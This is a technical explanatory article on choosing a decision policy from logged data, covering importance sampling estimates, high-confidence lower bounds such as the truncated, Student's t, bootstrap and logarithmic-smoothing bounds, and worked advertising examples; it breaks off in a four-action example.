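# Predicted return and guaranteed return when choosing a policy from logged data

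## Choosing a policy from logged data

Policy selection from logged data means choosing a new decision rule using only records collected under an older one. An organisation has repeatedly decided, for example, which advertisement to show a visitor or which dose to give a patient, and has recorded each decision and its outcome. It is now considering other rules that might do better but that it has never used. Researchers study this problem mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. They use the term "off-policy evaluation" for estimating how well a rule would do from data that a different rule produced.

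Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why trying new rules directly, instead of using logged data, is often a bad idea. Most reinforcement learning algorithms experiment freely while they learn, which is harmless in a simulator. But accurate simulators of patients, students or customers are hard to build, so the algorithms would have to experiment on real people. Logs from normal operation avoid this, but they only cover what happened under the old rule.

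### The decision and its terms

An advertising problem from Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation, will do for the definitions. A large company's website shows each visitor one of two classes of advertisement. Ten numbers summarise what the site knows about the visitor. The visitor clicks or doesn't, the ten numbers change accordingly, and the same person may come back, for up to ten visits in all. (Thomas ran this on a simulator that Adobe Research had fitted to real data from the company's site.)

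A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a policy might show a certain kind of visitor the first class of advertisement with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. A *trajectory* is one visitor's whole history of situations, advertisements and clicks. A click earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward, which here is the number of clicks. Some applications discount later rewards, so that a click next month counts for less than a click today, but Thomas doesn't here.

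Counting clicks over the whole history differs from the common approach, which treats every page view as a separate problem and aims for an immediate click. Aiming for immediate clicks does not necessarily produce the most clicks per person over many visits.

Most visitors never click, so a single return is little evidence of how good a policy is. The relevant measure is a policy's *expected return*, the average return over all the trajectories it could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Finite data can't determine this number exactly, even for the policy already running.

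The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the logged data. It is usually the current policy, though a log can mix several. For one of his tests, Thomas drew 90% of the trajectories from the current policy and 10% from a policy that picks between the two classes at random, and he describes this sort of mixture as common in industry. The *baseline* is the expected return that a new policy must be shown to reach before it replaces the old one. The natural choice is the expected return of the current policy. In the simulator, random choice gets a click on 0.27% of visits and the current policy gets one on about 0.43%, so the baseline is about 0.43%.

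The selector has a fixed set of trajectories and can't get more. Any assignment of probabilities to advertisements is a policy, so there are too many candidates to list. The site can always keep its current policy, so the selector doesn't have to choose a new one when none is good enough. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds this option into its algorithm, which returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found".

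All of this assumes that the future will resemble the past. Thomas gives the examples of a robot that has worn down and bacteria that have become resistant to a treatment since the data was collected. In both cases the log is out of date, and the methods below cannot detect the change. According to Thomas and colleagues, advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has run

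Averaging the logged returns gives a score for the behaviour policy. That average is inaccurate for a new policy, because the log contains too many of the trajectories the new policy would rarely produce and too few of those it would produce often. Importance sampling, an older technique from statistics, corrects for this by weighting each trajectory. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) was an early application of the technique to reinforcement learning.

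Write $\pi_b$ for the behaviour policy and $\pi_e$ for the new one. Take a trajectory $h$ with situations $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$. Its probability is a long product: the chance of the first situation, then at each step the probability of the action, the chance of the reward that followed and the chance of the next situation. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Everything else is the same under both policies, so it cancels when one divides:

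$$w(h) = \frac{\Pr(h \mid \pi_e)}{\Pr(h \mid \pi_b)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This ratio, the *importance weight*, is how much more likely the logged actions are under the new policy than under the behaviour policy. The method is usable because the probabilities of visitors' responses to advertisements cancel, so the site doesn't need to know them. It still needs the probabilities with which it chose its own actions, which some companies never stored. *Beyond IPS* (2026) deals with advertising systems that lack these records, where a classifier has to estimate the weights.

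Multiplying the weight by the return $G(h)$ gives the *importance-weighted return* of the trajectory. The importance sampling estimate is its average over the $n$ trajectories in the log:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(h_i)\, G(h_i)$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many hypothetical logs it would average out to the new policy's true expected return. To see why, take the expected value of one term when the behaviour policy generates the trajectory:

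$$\sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi_b)\, \frac{\Pr(h \mid \pi_e)}{\Pr(h \mid \pi_b)}\, G(h) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi_e)\, G(h)$$

The right-hand side is the expected return of $\pi_e$ by definition. The same argument with every return set to 1 shows that the weights average 1, which is a useful check on real data.

The left-hand sum runs only over trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce. If the new policy would show some visitors an advertisement that the old policy never showed them, those trajectories are missing from every possible log, and reweighting cannot recover them. The estimate is therefore unbiased only under a coverage condition: any action that the new policy might take in a situation must have had positive probability in that situation under the behaviour policy. A policy without any randomness covers only one action in each situation. Jiang and Xie mention that operators of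 one-step systems often add a little randomness to their choices so that their logs will be useful later.

Thomas proves that when the condition fails and returns can't be negative, the expected value of the importance sampling estimate is never above the true expected return. This underestimation could lead the site to reject a good policy, but it doesn't make a bad one look good on average.

### Five visitors by hand

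Suppose the current policy shows advertisement A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the proposed policy shows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The log has five visitors, each of whom comes twice. Each showing of A multiplies a visitor's weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each showing of B multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

| Visitor | Shown | Clicks | Weight | Weight × clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
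| 1 | A, A | 1 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 2 | A, B | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | B, A | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | B, B | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | A, A | 0 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 6.56 | 3.36 |

The current policy averaged 3/5 = 0.60 clicks per visitor. The importance sampling estimate for the proposed policy is 3.36/5 = 0.67, so the proposal looks better.

If a sixth visitor saw A twice and clicked both times, that trajectory alone would contribute 2.56 × 2 = 5.12, and the estimate would jump to 8.48/6 = 1.41 clicks per visitor. The trajectory would count as more than five clicks, even though each visitor has two visits and can click at most twice. The estimate is right on average but can be far off on any particular log.

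*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(h_i)\, G(h_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(h_i)}$$

This gives 3.36/6.56 = 0.51 for the original five visitors and 8.48/9.12 = 0.93 when the sixth is included. The result is a weighted average of the visitors' actual returns, so it can't fall outside their range, and a huge weight increases the denominator as well as the numerator.

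For the original five visitors, the two estimates disagree about whether the proposed policy is better than the current one, which returned 0.60. One estimate for the proposed policy is 0.67, and the weighted estimate is 0.51. Suppose that A actually earns a click on 30% of visits and B on 10%. Then the proposed policy is better, with an expected return of 0.52 against 0.40 for the current one. The weighted estimate was close to the correct value, but the site would still have rejected the proposed policy because the current policy's logged return was high by chance. Five visitors are far too few, but the same thing happens with much larger logs when clicks are rare or trajectories are long.

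### What the weighting costs

Weighted importance sampling gives an estimate that is biased towards the behaviour policy's expected return until the log is large. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the logged return, which measures how well the behaviour policy does. As the log grows, the average weight approaches 1, so the weighted and ordinary formulas give increasingly similar results and the weighted estimate converges to the correct value.

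This is usually a good trade. Thomas compared the estimators on a small grid where an agent moves from one corner to the other, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. He used 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moves at random to estimate the return of a much better policy. The ordinary estimate was 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimals. But roughly 70% of the individual importance-weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68.3. A small log from this kind of distribution will usually give an estimate that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high. Across his comparisons, weighted importance sampling typically had a mean squared error several orders of magnitude lower than the ordinary version.

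The trouble gets worse as trajectories get longer, because the weight is a product with one factor per step. Jiang and Xie give an example with one situation and two actions, where the behaviour policy picks at random and the new policy always picks the same action. Over ten steps, only one trajectory in 1,024 matches the new policy. It gets a weight of 1,024, and all the others get zero. In their error guarantee, each further step doubles the data needed for the same accuracy. They add that the weighted version has similar trouble with long trajectories.

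Even when coverage holds, it can be useless in practice. In another of Thomas's grid comparisons, the new policy would produce one particular sequence of moves about half the time, but the behaviour policy would produce it with a probability of only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. After four million trajectories, the weighted estimate was still close to the behaviour policy's expected return of 0.90, although the new policy's was 0.97.

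Weighted importance sampling lacks the ordinary version's protection against overestimates when an action never appears in the log. In a counterexample adapted from Thomas, the site has only ever shown B, which everyone clicks, and the new policy would show A, which nobody clicks, half the time. The new policy's true click rate is 0.5, but the weighted estimate is 1 however much data the site logs.

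Another way to score an untried policy is a model-based estimate, which fits a model of how visitors respond to each action and calculates the policy's return inside that model. A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's predictions and adds an importance-weighted average of the model's errors on the logged actions. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark on debt collection, includes this method.

### A prediction and a guarantee

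Any of these methods gives a *predicted return*, a point estimate of a policy's expected return. Thomas and colleagues compute it with weighted importance sampling. The selector could simply choose the candidate with the highest predicted return.

Thomas thinks users are right to be sceptical of such predictions, because they are known to have high variance and usually come with no indication of how far off they might be. He therefore also computes a *lower bound* from the same kind of data. The probability that this bound exceeds the policy's true expected return is at most δ, a tolerance the user sets. In the advertising problem, with 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, one new policy had a predicted click rate of 0.00484 and a lower bound of 0.00447. Both were above the current policy's rate of 0.00432, so it was easy to choose the new policy.

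When there are many candidates, the policy with the highest predicted return may not have the highest lower bound. Thomas opens his chapter on policy improvement with this point. He argues that if the organisation will only deploy a policy whose bound is high enough, the search for a candidate should consider both its predicted return and the bound it is likely to get. Otherwise the search may well select a policy with an excellent predicted return but a bound too low for the organisation to deploy it.

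The selector has a predicted return and a guaranteed return for each policy, but can run only one policy. If one candidate has the higher predicted return and another has the higher guaranteed return, the selector must decide whether to replace the current policy and, if so, with which candidate.

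## What a high-confidence lower bound says and how it is computed

In the advertising problem, the new policy's 95% lower bound (0.00447) was below its predicted click rate (0.00484). The size of the gap depends on the data and on the method used to compute the bound. On logs of this kind, some correct methods give bounds far below zero.

### The definition

Write $V(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy, $D$ for the log and $B(D)$ for the number that some method computes from the log. In the definition that Thomas uses, $B(D)$ is a 1 − δ lower bound if

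$$\Pr\big(V(\pi) \ge B(D)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Only the log is random here. The policy, its expected return and δ are fixed, but different visitors would have produced a different log, and the method could then have given a different lower bound. With δ = 0.05, the bound may exceed the true expected return on at most 5% of the logs the site could have collected.

If returns can't be negative, a method that always outputs zero meets this condition, so a valid bound isn't necessarily useful. It should also be *tight*, meaning close to $V(\pi)$.

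The condition covers a single policy that the selector chose before looking at the log. Thomas and colleagues point out that if the selector computes bounds for two policies from the same log and deploys whichever passes, the chance of an error can be as large as 2δ.

### Confidence is not the probability that the policy is good

Thomas gives the example of an executive who asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's expected return, and the researcher's method gives 0.8. The researcher should report that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound. It would be wrong to report that the expected return is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because the log is now fixed and no randomness remains, so 0.8 is either below the expected return or above it. Thomas says that he often encountered this misunderstanding when he presented the work.

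A policy can pass a test at 95% confidence and still have a chance of being good that is far below 95%. Suppose a company tests 1,000 policies, each on its own fresh log, and only 10 are better than the baseline. With δ = 0.05, up to about 50 of the other 990 will pass by luck. Even if all 10 good policies pass, as few as about one in six of the passing policies may be good, although every bound is a valid 95% bound. To calculate the probability that a particular policy is good, one also needs to know how common good policies were before testing, and the log doesn't contain that.

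### An uncertain average and a variable return

A lower bound on expected return applies to the average over many runs, not to the outcome of a single run. In the advertising simulator, the new policy's true click rate was about 0.00496 per visit, or 0.0496 clicks per visitor over ten visits. At least 95% of visitors therefore never click, and their return is zero, even though the lower bound guarantees an average of 0.0447 clicks per visitor.

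The same goes for a quantile, such as the return that 95% of runs exceed, and for a tail average, such as the mean of the worst 5% of returns. Both are zero in this case. They describe how returns vary from run to run under the policy, and collecting more data would not raise them. But a lower bound on the average depends on how much the selector has learned, so it generally rises towards the true average as the log grows.

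A high-confidence lower bound on a policy's average return can be close to that average even when individual returns vary widely. Suppose a policy returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the log contains a million trajectories from that policy. About half of the runs return 0, but the log determines the average almost exactly, and a 95% lower bound is about 0.499.

The second policy always returns 0.6. The log has only 100 trajectories, and the behaviour policy took the second policy's action 1% of the time, so about one trajectory is informative. The importance sampling estimate is 0 if no trajectory contains that action (which happens 37% of the time), 0.6 if one does and 1.2 if two do. The log cannot establish that the return never varies, and a valid lower bound will usually be close to zero.

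Someone choosing by the lower bound would pick the coin flip, although the other policy has a higher average return and never has a bad run. The bound protects against uncertainty about a policy's average return, but not against returns that vary widely around a well-measured average.

### Putting a bound on risk instead

Guarantees can also cover the variability of returns or other measures of risk. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) argues for high-confidence statements about the variance of returns, because a guarantee on the average may not be enough in real applications. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) gives a single method that covers many risk measures in one-step problems ("contextual bandits") with bounded rewards and a known behaviour policy.

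They start by estimating the whole distribution of rewards under the new policy, again with importance weights. For every level $t$, this gives an estimate of the probability that the reward is at most $t$. They then compute a number $R(\pi)$ that, with probability at least 1 − δ, exceeds the error of this estimate at every level. Many risk measures have the property that if no point of the distribution moves by more than some amount, the risk measure moves by at most $L$ times that amount, for a known constant $L$. So if $\hat\rho_\pi$ is the risk measure computed from the estimated distribution, a lower bound on the true value is

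$$\hat\rho_\pi - L\,R(\pi)$$

For a single fixed policy, one version of the error term is

$$R(\pi) = (\sigma_\pi + 1)\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\ln\frac{8}{\delta}} + r_\pi$$

$\sigma_\pi$ is the square root of the average of $1/p^2$ over the log, where $p$ is the behaviour policy's probability of the action that the new policy would choose in each logged situation. Situations where $p = 0$ contribute nothing to $\sigma_\pi$, and $r_\pi$ is the fraction of the log where this happens.

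This example uses mean minus variance as the risk measure for the two policies above. For returns between 0 and 1, $L$ is 4. The coin flip scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and with a million of its own trajectories $R(\pi)$ is about 0.013, so its lower bound is 0.20. The constant policy's true score is 0.6, but its $\sigma_\pi$ is 100 and it has only 100 trajectories, so $R(\pi)$ is about 64. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless. With a million trajectories of its own, the constant policy would have a lower bound of 0.55, well above the coin flip's.

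The constant $L$ is the price of using this recipe for risk. It is 1 for the plain average here, 4 for mean minus variance, and 20 for an average over the worst 5% of rewards. (The tail average that Wan and colleagues themselves write out, conditional value-at-risk, runs over the highest rewards, so it doesn't measure bad outcomes in this setting.)

### Why heavy tails are a problem

The bounds below are on expected return, and all start from the importance-weighted returns $X_1, \dots, X_n$, one for each trajectory. These are independent, and under the coverage condition their expected value is $V(\pi)$. Each bound is a number computed from these $n$ samples that is very probably below $V(\pi)$.

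Concentration inequalities are standard statistical tools for this. The best known, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a lower bound by subtracting $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ from the sample mean, where $b$ is the largest value a sample could take. For importance-weighted returns, $b$ can be far larger than any value observed. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example from mountain car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. Over 100,000 trajectories, the average importance-weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316. The largest possible return was over a billion, because the most extreme ratio of action probabilities could in principle occur at all 20 steps.

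An exact bound has to hold for every distribution that the assumptions allow, including one where a trajectory near the maximum occasionally turns up. A single return of a billion would add 10,000 to the average of this log. Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough to absorb such accidents, even though nobody observed one. These are the 95% lower bounds that Thomas and colleagues got from the same data:

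| Inequality | What the margin depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value, divided by n, and the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Truncated | A chosen cut-off, and the sample variance after the cut | 0.154 |

All four bounds are valid, but the first two are uninformative because the expected return can't be below zero. Anderson's inequality doesn't use the figure of a billion, but it requires all trajectories to come from one behaviour policy and tends to be loose for distributions without a long tail.

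### The truncated inequality

The truncated inequality, in the last row, is the contribution of *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. It relies on the fact that cutting down large values can only lower an average. Choose a cut-off $c$ and replace each $X_i$ with $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. The mean of the $Y_i$ is at most $V(\pi)$, so any lower bound on that mean is also a lower bound on $V(\pi)$. And the $Y_i$ can't exceed $c$, so the empirical Bernstein inequality now works with $c$ in place of a billion. With $\bar Y$ for the sample mean and $s_Y^2$ for the sample variance of the capped values, the bound is

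$$\bar Y \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,s_Y^2}{n}}$$

The middle term lowers the bound to account for the range. On the mountain car data, a cut-off of about 100 was best. With that cut-off and 95,000 trajectories in the calculation, the middle term lowers the bound by about 0.009, compared with about 130,000 without the cut-off.

A low cut-off reduces the two penalties but also reduces $\bar Y$. Whether this raises the bound depends on the amount of data. In the earlier two-visit example, the proposed policy's expected return was 0.52, and the largest possible importance-weighted return was 5.12. If every outcome occurs exactly as often as expected in a log of 500 visitors, the 95% bound without a cut-off is 0.304. A cut-off of 2.56 lowers the mean by 0.058 but lowers the penalties by slightly more, so the bound rises to 0.315. With 5,000 visitors,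 the penalties are already small, and the same cut-off would lower the bound from 0.471 to 0.425.

The cut-off $c$ must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, because the proof requires a fixed number. Both 2015 papers set aside one twentieth of the trajectories, use them to predict which $c$ will give the highest bound on the rest, and then compute the bound with that $c$. Thomas's dissertation sets aside one fifth. An earlier method by Bottou and colleagues (2013) used the fifth-largest importance weight in the log as its threshold and set any weight at or above it to zero. That threshold comes from the same data as the bound, so the method's guarantee is only approximate. In Thomas's grid experiments, its bounds were also lower than those from the truncated inequality.

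The bound requires only that the $X_i$ are independent and non-negative, and that none has an expected value above $V(\pi)$. They needn't have the same distribution, so the log can mix several behaviour policies. Computing the bound doesn't require knowing the largest possible weight. If coverage fails, the bound is looser but still valid, because importance sampling then underestimates $V(\pi)$ on average.

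A tight bound still takes a lot of data. On a simulated advertising problem with a true expected return of about 0.086 clicks per visitor, Thomas and colleagues computed a 95% lower bound of 0.077 from 2 million trajectories and 0.0803 from 5 million. The gap between the bound and the true return shrank from 0.009 to 0.0057, which matches a margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories.

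### Student's t and the bootstrap

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* adds two constructions that make stronger assumptions and get tighter bounds in return. The first is the one-sided Student's t-test found in any statistics textbook. With $\bar X$ for the sample mean and $s$ for the sample standard deviation, the bound is

$$\bar X - \frac{s}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a quantile of Student's distribution, about 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and a large log. This assumes that the sample mean has a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes that nearly true for large enough logs, but with long-tailed weights "large enough" can be very large.

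Here are the bounds for the two-visit example, again for logs with exactly the expected outcomes. The current policy's expected return is 0.40.

| Visitors | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein, no cut | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.304 | 0.443 |
| 5,000 | 0.431 | 0.471 | 0.496 |
| 50,000 | 0.492 | 0.506 | 0.512 |

With 500 visitors, only the t-test would support replacing the current policy. The original five visitors would not be enough under any of the three methods, because even the t-test's lower bound is −0.36.

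The other construction is the bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of the sample mean from the log. It draws $n$ values from $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with replacement, takes their mean, and does this 2,000 times. The spread of these means estimates how much the sample mean would vary across 2,000 fresh logs. The simplest bootstrap bound for δ = 0.05 is the 5th percentile of the 2,000 means.

Thomas and colleagues use a refinement called BCa ("bias corrected and accelerated"), which takes a somewhat different percentile. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $z_{1-\delta}$ for its 1 − δ quantile. BCa takes the percentile $\Phi(z_L)$, where

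$$z_L = z_0 - \frac{z_{1-\delta} - z_0}{1 + a\,(z_{1-\delta} - z_0)}$$

The constant $z_0$ is computed from the fraction of resampled means that fall below the original mean, and is zero if exactly half do. The constant $a$ measures skew and is computed by recalculating the mean $n$ times, leaving out a different value each time. When both are zero, the formula returns the 5th percentile. Occasional large values make $a$ positive. With $a$ = 0.1 and $z_0$ = 0, BCa uses roughly the 8th percentile, which gives a higher bound.

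BCa assumes that resampling from the log imitates collecting new logs. This is false for any finite log, because a trajectory type that never occurred in the log can't appear in a resample. Thomas and colleagues defend BCa on the grounds that it is commonly used in medical research.

### The gamma test

Thomas and colleagues tested how often each method's lower bound exceeds the true mean. They drew samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. For sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, they computed 95% lower bounds over 100,000 trials and counted how many exceeded 100. The allowed error rate was 5%.

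The truncated inequality never overshot. The t-test overshot less than the allowed 5% of the time with small samples and approached 5% as samples grew. BCa overshot about 5% of the time at every sample size. Thomas repeated the test in his dissertation with a million trials and samples as small as 5, and BCa overshot slightly more than 5% of the time at most sample sizes.

A method that is allowed to overshoot 5% of the time but never does gives bounds that are lower than necessary. Some of this looseness remains, relative to the t-test, however large the sample. For δ = 0.05, the last term of the truncated bound is $2.72\,s_Y/\sqrt n$, while the t-test subtracts about $1.645\,s/\sqrt n$. Even when the range no longer matters, the exact method needs about 2.7 times as much data as the t-test to get the same margin.

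The t-test is conservative here because of the skew. Its bound is too high only when the sample mean is well above the true mean. With a long upper tail, this usually happens because the sample contains a few very large values. Those values also increase the standard deviation, so the test subtracts more from the sample mean. Thomas and colleagues warn that this is only a tendency and that the error rate can exceed δ for some distributions.

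They chose the gamma distribution because its tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns, but it is less extreme. The largest of 2,000 gamma samples is typically about five times the mean, while the largest value in the mountain car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. The dissertation also reports error rates for real importance weights in a grid world, mountain car and the advertising simulator. The exact methods' error rates were again near zero, and those of the t-test and BCa were roughly 5%. However, 100 trials per setting are too few to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 8%.

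### Exact and approximate guarantees

Thomas calls a method *exact* if its error rate is at most δ for every sample size, without extra assumptions that might be false. The Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein, Anderson and truncated inequalities are exact. The t-test and BCa are *approximate*, which means their error rate should be near δ but may exceed it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* therefore calls an algorithm "safe" if it uses the truncated inequality and "semi-safe" if it uses the t-test or BCa.

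Even an exact guarantee assumes that the future resembles the past and that the logged action probabilities are right. Thomas and colleagues argue that if visitors' behaviour is drifting, treating the sample mean as normally distributed may be a smaller mistake than assuming the future resembles the past. This seems reasonable for a log of 100,000 trajectories, but it is less convincing for a few hundred with extreme weights, because the two errors can add up.

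Approximate methods also allow the use of weighted importance sampling, which is a better estimator. It is not an average of independent unbiased terms, so the exact inequalities don't apply to it, but one can bootstrap it like any other statistic. In Thomas's experiments, BCa with a weighted estimator gave the tightest bounds but also the worst failures. Weighted estimates from small logs are biased towards the behaviour policy's return, so when the new policy was worse, the "lower bound" was often above its true return. In one grid comparison, the bound was too high even on average.

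Thomas finds this concerning but not damning, because the bounds were still reasonable lower bounds on the better of the two policies' returns. They would therefore rarely have led anyone to replace the current policy with a worse one. This argument holds if the baseline is the behaviour policy's own return, but not if an organisation sets a lower baseline, for instance because the new policy is cheaper to run.

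*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) accepts approximate bounds because it considers the guaranteed ones too loose to use. The researchers trained new policies on logged mountain car data and repeatedly computed bootstrap bounds to see when a policy was ready to deploy. Two of the three learning algorithms produced policies better than the one that had collected the data. Bounds from a fitted model of the environment and from a weighted doubly robust estimate detected this improvement, but the bound from weighted importance sampling never did. For one of the algorithms, the two successful bounds showed the improvement with 95% confidence by the fourth of ten rounds.

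Radi and colleagues conclude that estimators that depend less on the behaviour policy are better. But a bootstrap measures only how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. If the fitted model is systematically too optimistic, all 2,000 resamples can share that error, and the bound will be too high without any sign of it. Mountain car is easy to model, so it is a weak test of this problem.

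### Tighter exact bounds since 2015

Later work has narrowed the gap between exact and approximate bounds, mostly for one-step problems. According to Wan and colleagues, a 2025 result by Jin and colleagues extends the empirical Bernstein inequality to unbounded weights and dependent data. It assigns a bound of minus infinity to any policy that would, in some logged situation, take an action the behaviour policy could never have taken there. Wan and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for the fraction of such situations, so a policy with only a few of them still gets a usable bound.

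Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace the hard cut-off with a gradual one. They work with costs and upper bounds, but in terms of rewards, their estimator averages $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(1 + \lambda X_i)$ instead of $X_i$, for some $\lambda > 0$. With λ = 0.01, a value of 1 becomes 0.995 and a value of 1,000 becomes 240.

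The bound follows from a short argument. If the $X_i$ are independent and non-negative with mean $V$, the expected value of the product of all the $(1 + \lambda X_i)$ is $(1+\lambda V)^n$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its expected value by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\prod_{i=1}^n (1+\lambda X_i) \le \frac{(1+\lambda V)^n}{\delta}$$

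Taking logarithms and solving for $V$ gives

$$V \ge \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ln(1+\lambda X_i) - \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right) - 1\right]$$

This is exact for every $n$, as long as λ doesn't depend on the data. The largest possible value doesn't appear anywhere.

One can also read the argument as a series of fair bets. A gambler starts with 1 and reinvests everything, and each bet multiplies the gambler's money by $(1+\lambda X_i)/(1+\lambda V)$, which has an expected value of 1. The bound fails only if the gambler ends up with more than 1/δ. Statisticians call such bounds betting bounds. Ville's inequality, a stronger version of Markov's, shows that the probability that the gambler *ever* reaches 1/δ is also at most δ. With a fixed λ, the bound therefore holds at all log sizes at once, which makes it a confidence sequence. An analyst can recompute it every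 day and stop as soon as it reaches the baseline. Doing that with an ordinary 95% bound would push the error rate above 5%.

In the two-visit example, this bound is 0.412 for 500 visitors with λ = 0.1, and 0.484 for 5,000 with λ = 0.03. The empirical Bernstein bounds were 0.304 and 0.471, and the t bounds were 0.443 and 0.496. So at 500 visitors an exact method can now show that the proposed policy beats 0.40. (The argument needs only independence and non-negative values, so it also works for weights over whole trajectories, although Sakhi and colleagues treat one-step problems and leave sequential ones to future work.)

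Sakhi and colleagues compared several bounds on logs they simulated from classification datasets, where the true expected reward is available. On one dataset with 256 logged decisions, an older empirical Bernstein bound for clipped weights guaranteed 8% of the new policy's true reward, and logarithmic smoothing guaranteed 64%. With 16,384 decisions, the figures were 86% and 96.5%. The strongest existing competitor, which adds a small constant to the behaviour policy's probabilities, guaranteed 63% and 96%. Sakhi and colleagues prove that the logarithmic smoothing bound is never looser than this competitor for the same λ, and it was the tightest across about 500 simulated scenarios. Most of the improvement over the older clipping bound doesn't depend on the logarithm, since their own improved bound for clipping also guaranteed 64% with the smaller log. That bound caps the product of weight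 and reward, as Thomas and colleagues had done, whereas the usual practice is to cap the weight alone.

The method doesn't cover doubly robust estimates, whose terms can have either sign. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) points out two further limits of a version for learning policies. That version assumes a single batch of data, so it offers no way to retrain on all past data when a new batch arrives. Its error guarantee also contains a variance-like term that doesn't vanish even if the behaviour policy is already the best available. The paper adapts the objective and estimator to data that arrive in successive batches, and obtains faster convergence.

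## Why the policy with the best prediction may not have the best bound

Most of the bounds described so far have the form Thomas gives, which is the sample mean minus a positive term that goes to zero as the log grows. The sample mean is the prediction, and the positive term is the *width*. A policy can therefore have a poor bound because its prediction is low or its width is large, and two policies can differ in both.

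### When the bounds cross

For a log of $n$ trajectories, write $m$ for a policy's predicted return and $s$ for the standard deviation of its importance-weighted returns. When the log is large, the Student's t bound is

$$m - \frac{z\,s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $z$ depends only on the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. Two policies scored on the same log share $n$ and $z$, so only $s$ makes their widths differ.

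Suppose policy 1 has the higher prediction and the larger standard deviation, so $m_1 > m_2$ and $s_1 > s_2$. The two bounds are equal when

$$m_1 - \frac{z\,s_1}{\sqrt n} = m_2 - \frac{z\,s_2}{\sqrt n}$$

Moving the predictions to one side and the widths to the other gives $m_1 - m_2 = z(s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt n$, and so

$$\sqrt n = \frac{z\,(s_1 - s_2)}{m_1 - m_2}$$

Policy 2 has the higher bound with fewer trajectories than this, despite its lower prediction. With more trajectories, policy 1 has both the higher prediction and the higher bound. If $s_1$ is no larger than $s_2$, policy 1 has the higher bound at every log size.

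The formula gives the square root of $n$, so the crossing point can be at a very large $n$. Halving the difference between the predictions quadruples the data the site needs before the rankings agree. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases $z$ to 2.326, which doubles the required log size. At 50% confidence, $z$ is zero and the bound equals the prediction.

### An example with four actions

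Suppose a site chooses one of four actions for each visitor, and each choice either succeeds (return 1) or fails (return 0). A candidate policy always takes the same action.

| Action | Probability under the behaviour policy | Success rate | Weight of a matching record | Standard deviation of weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.43 | 0.705 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.66 | 10 | 2.483 |
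| B | 0.02 | 0.80 | 50 | 6.274 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.10 | 5.56 | 0.739 |

The baseline is the current policy's expected return, which is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.66 + 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.52. Always taking D would be much worse, so the candidates are A, C and B.

The last column follows from the definition of the weights. If the behaviour policy takes an action with probability $p$ and the action succeeds with probability $r$, the weighted return is $1/p$ with probability $pr$ and zero otherwise. Its mean is $r$ and the mean of its square is $r/p$, so its standard deviation is

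$$s = \sqrt{\frac{r}{p} - r^2}$$

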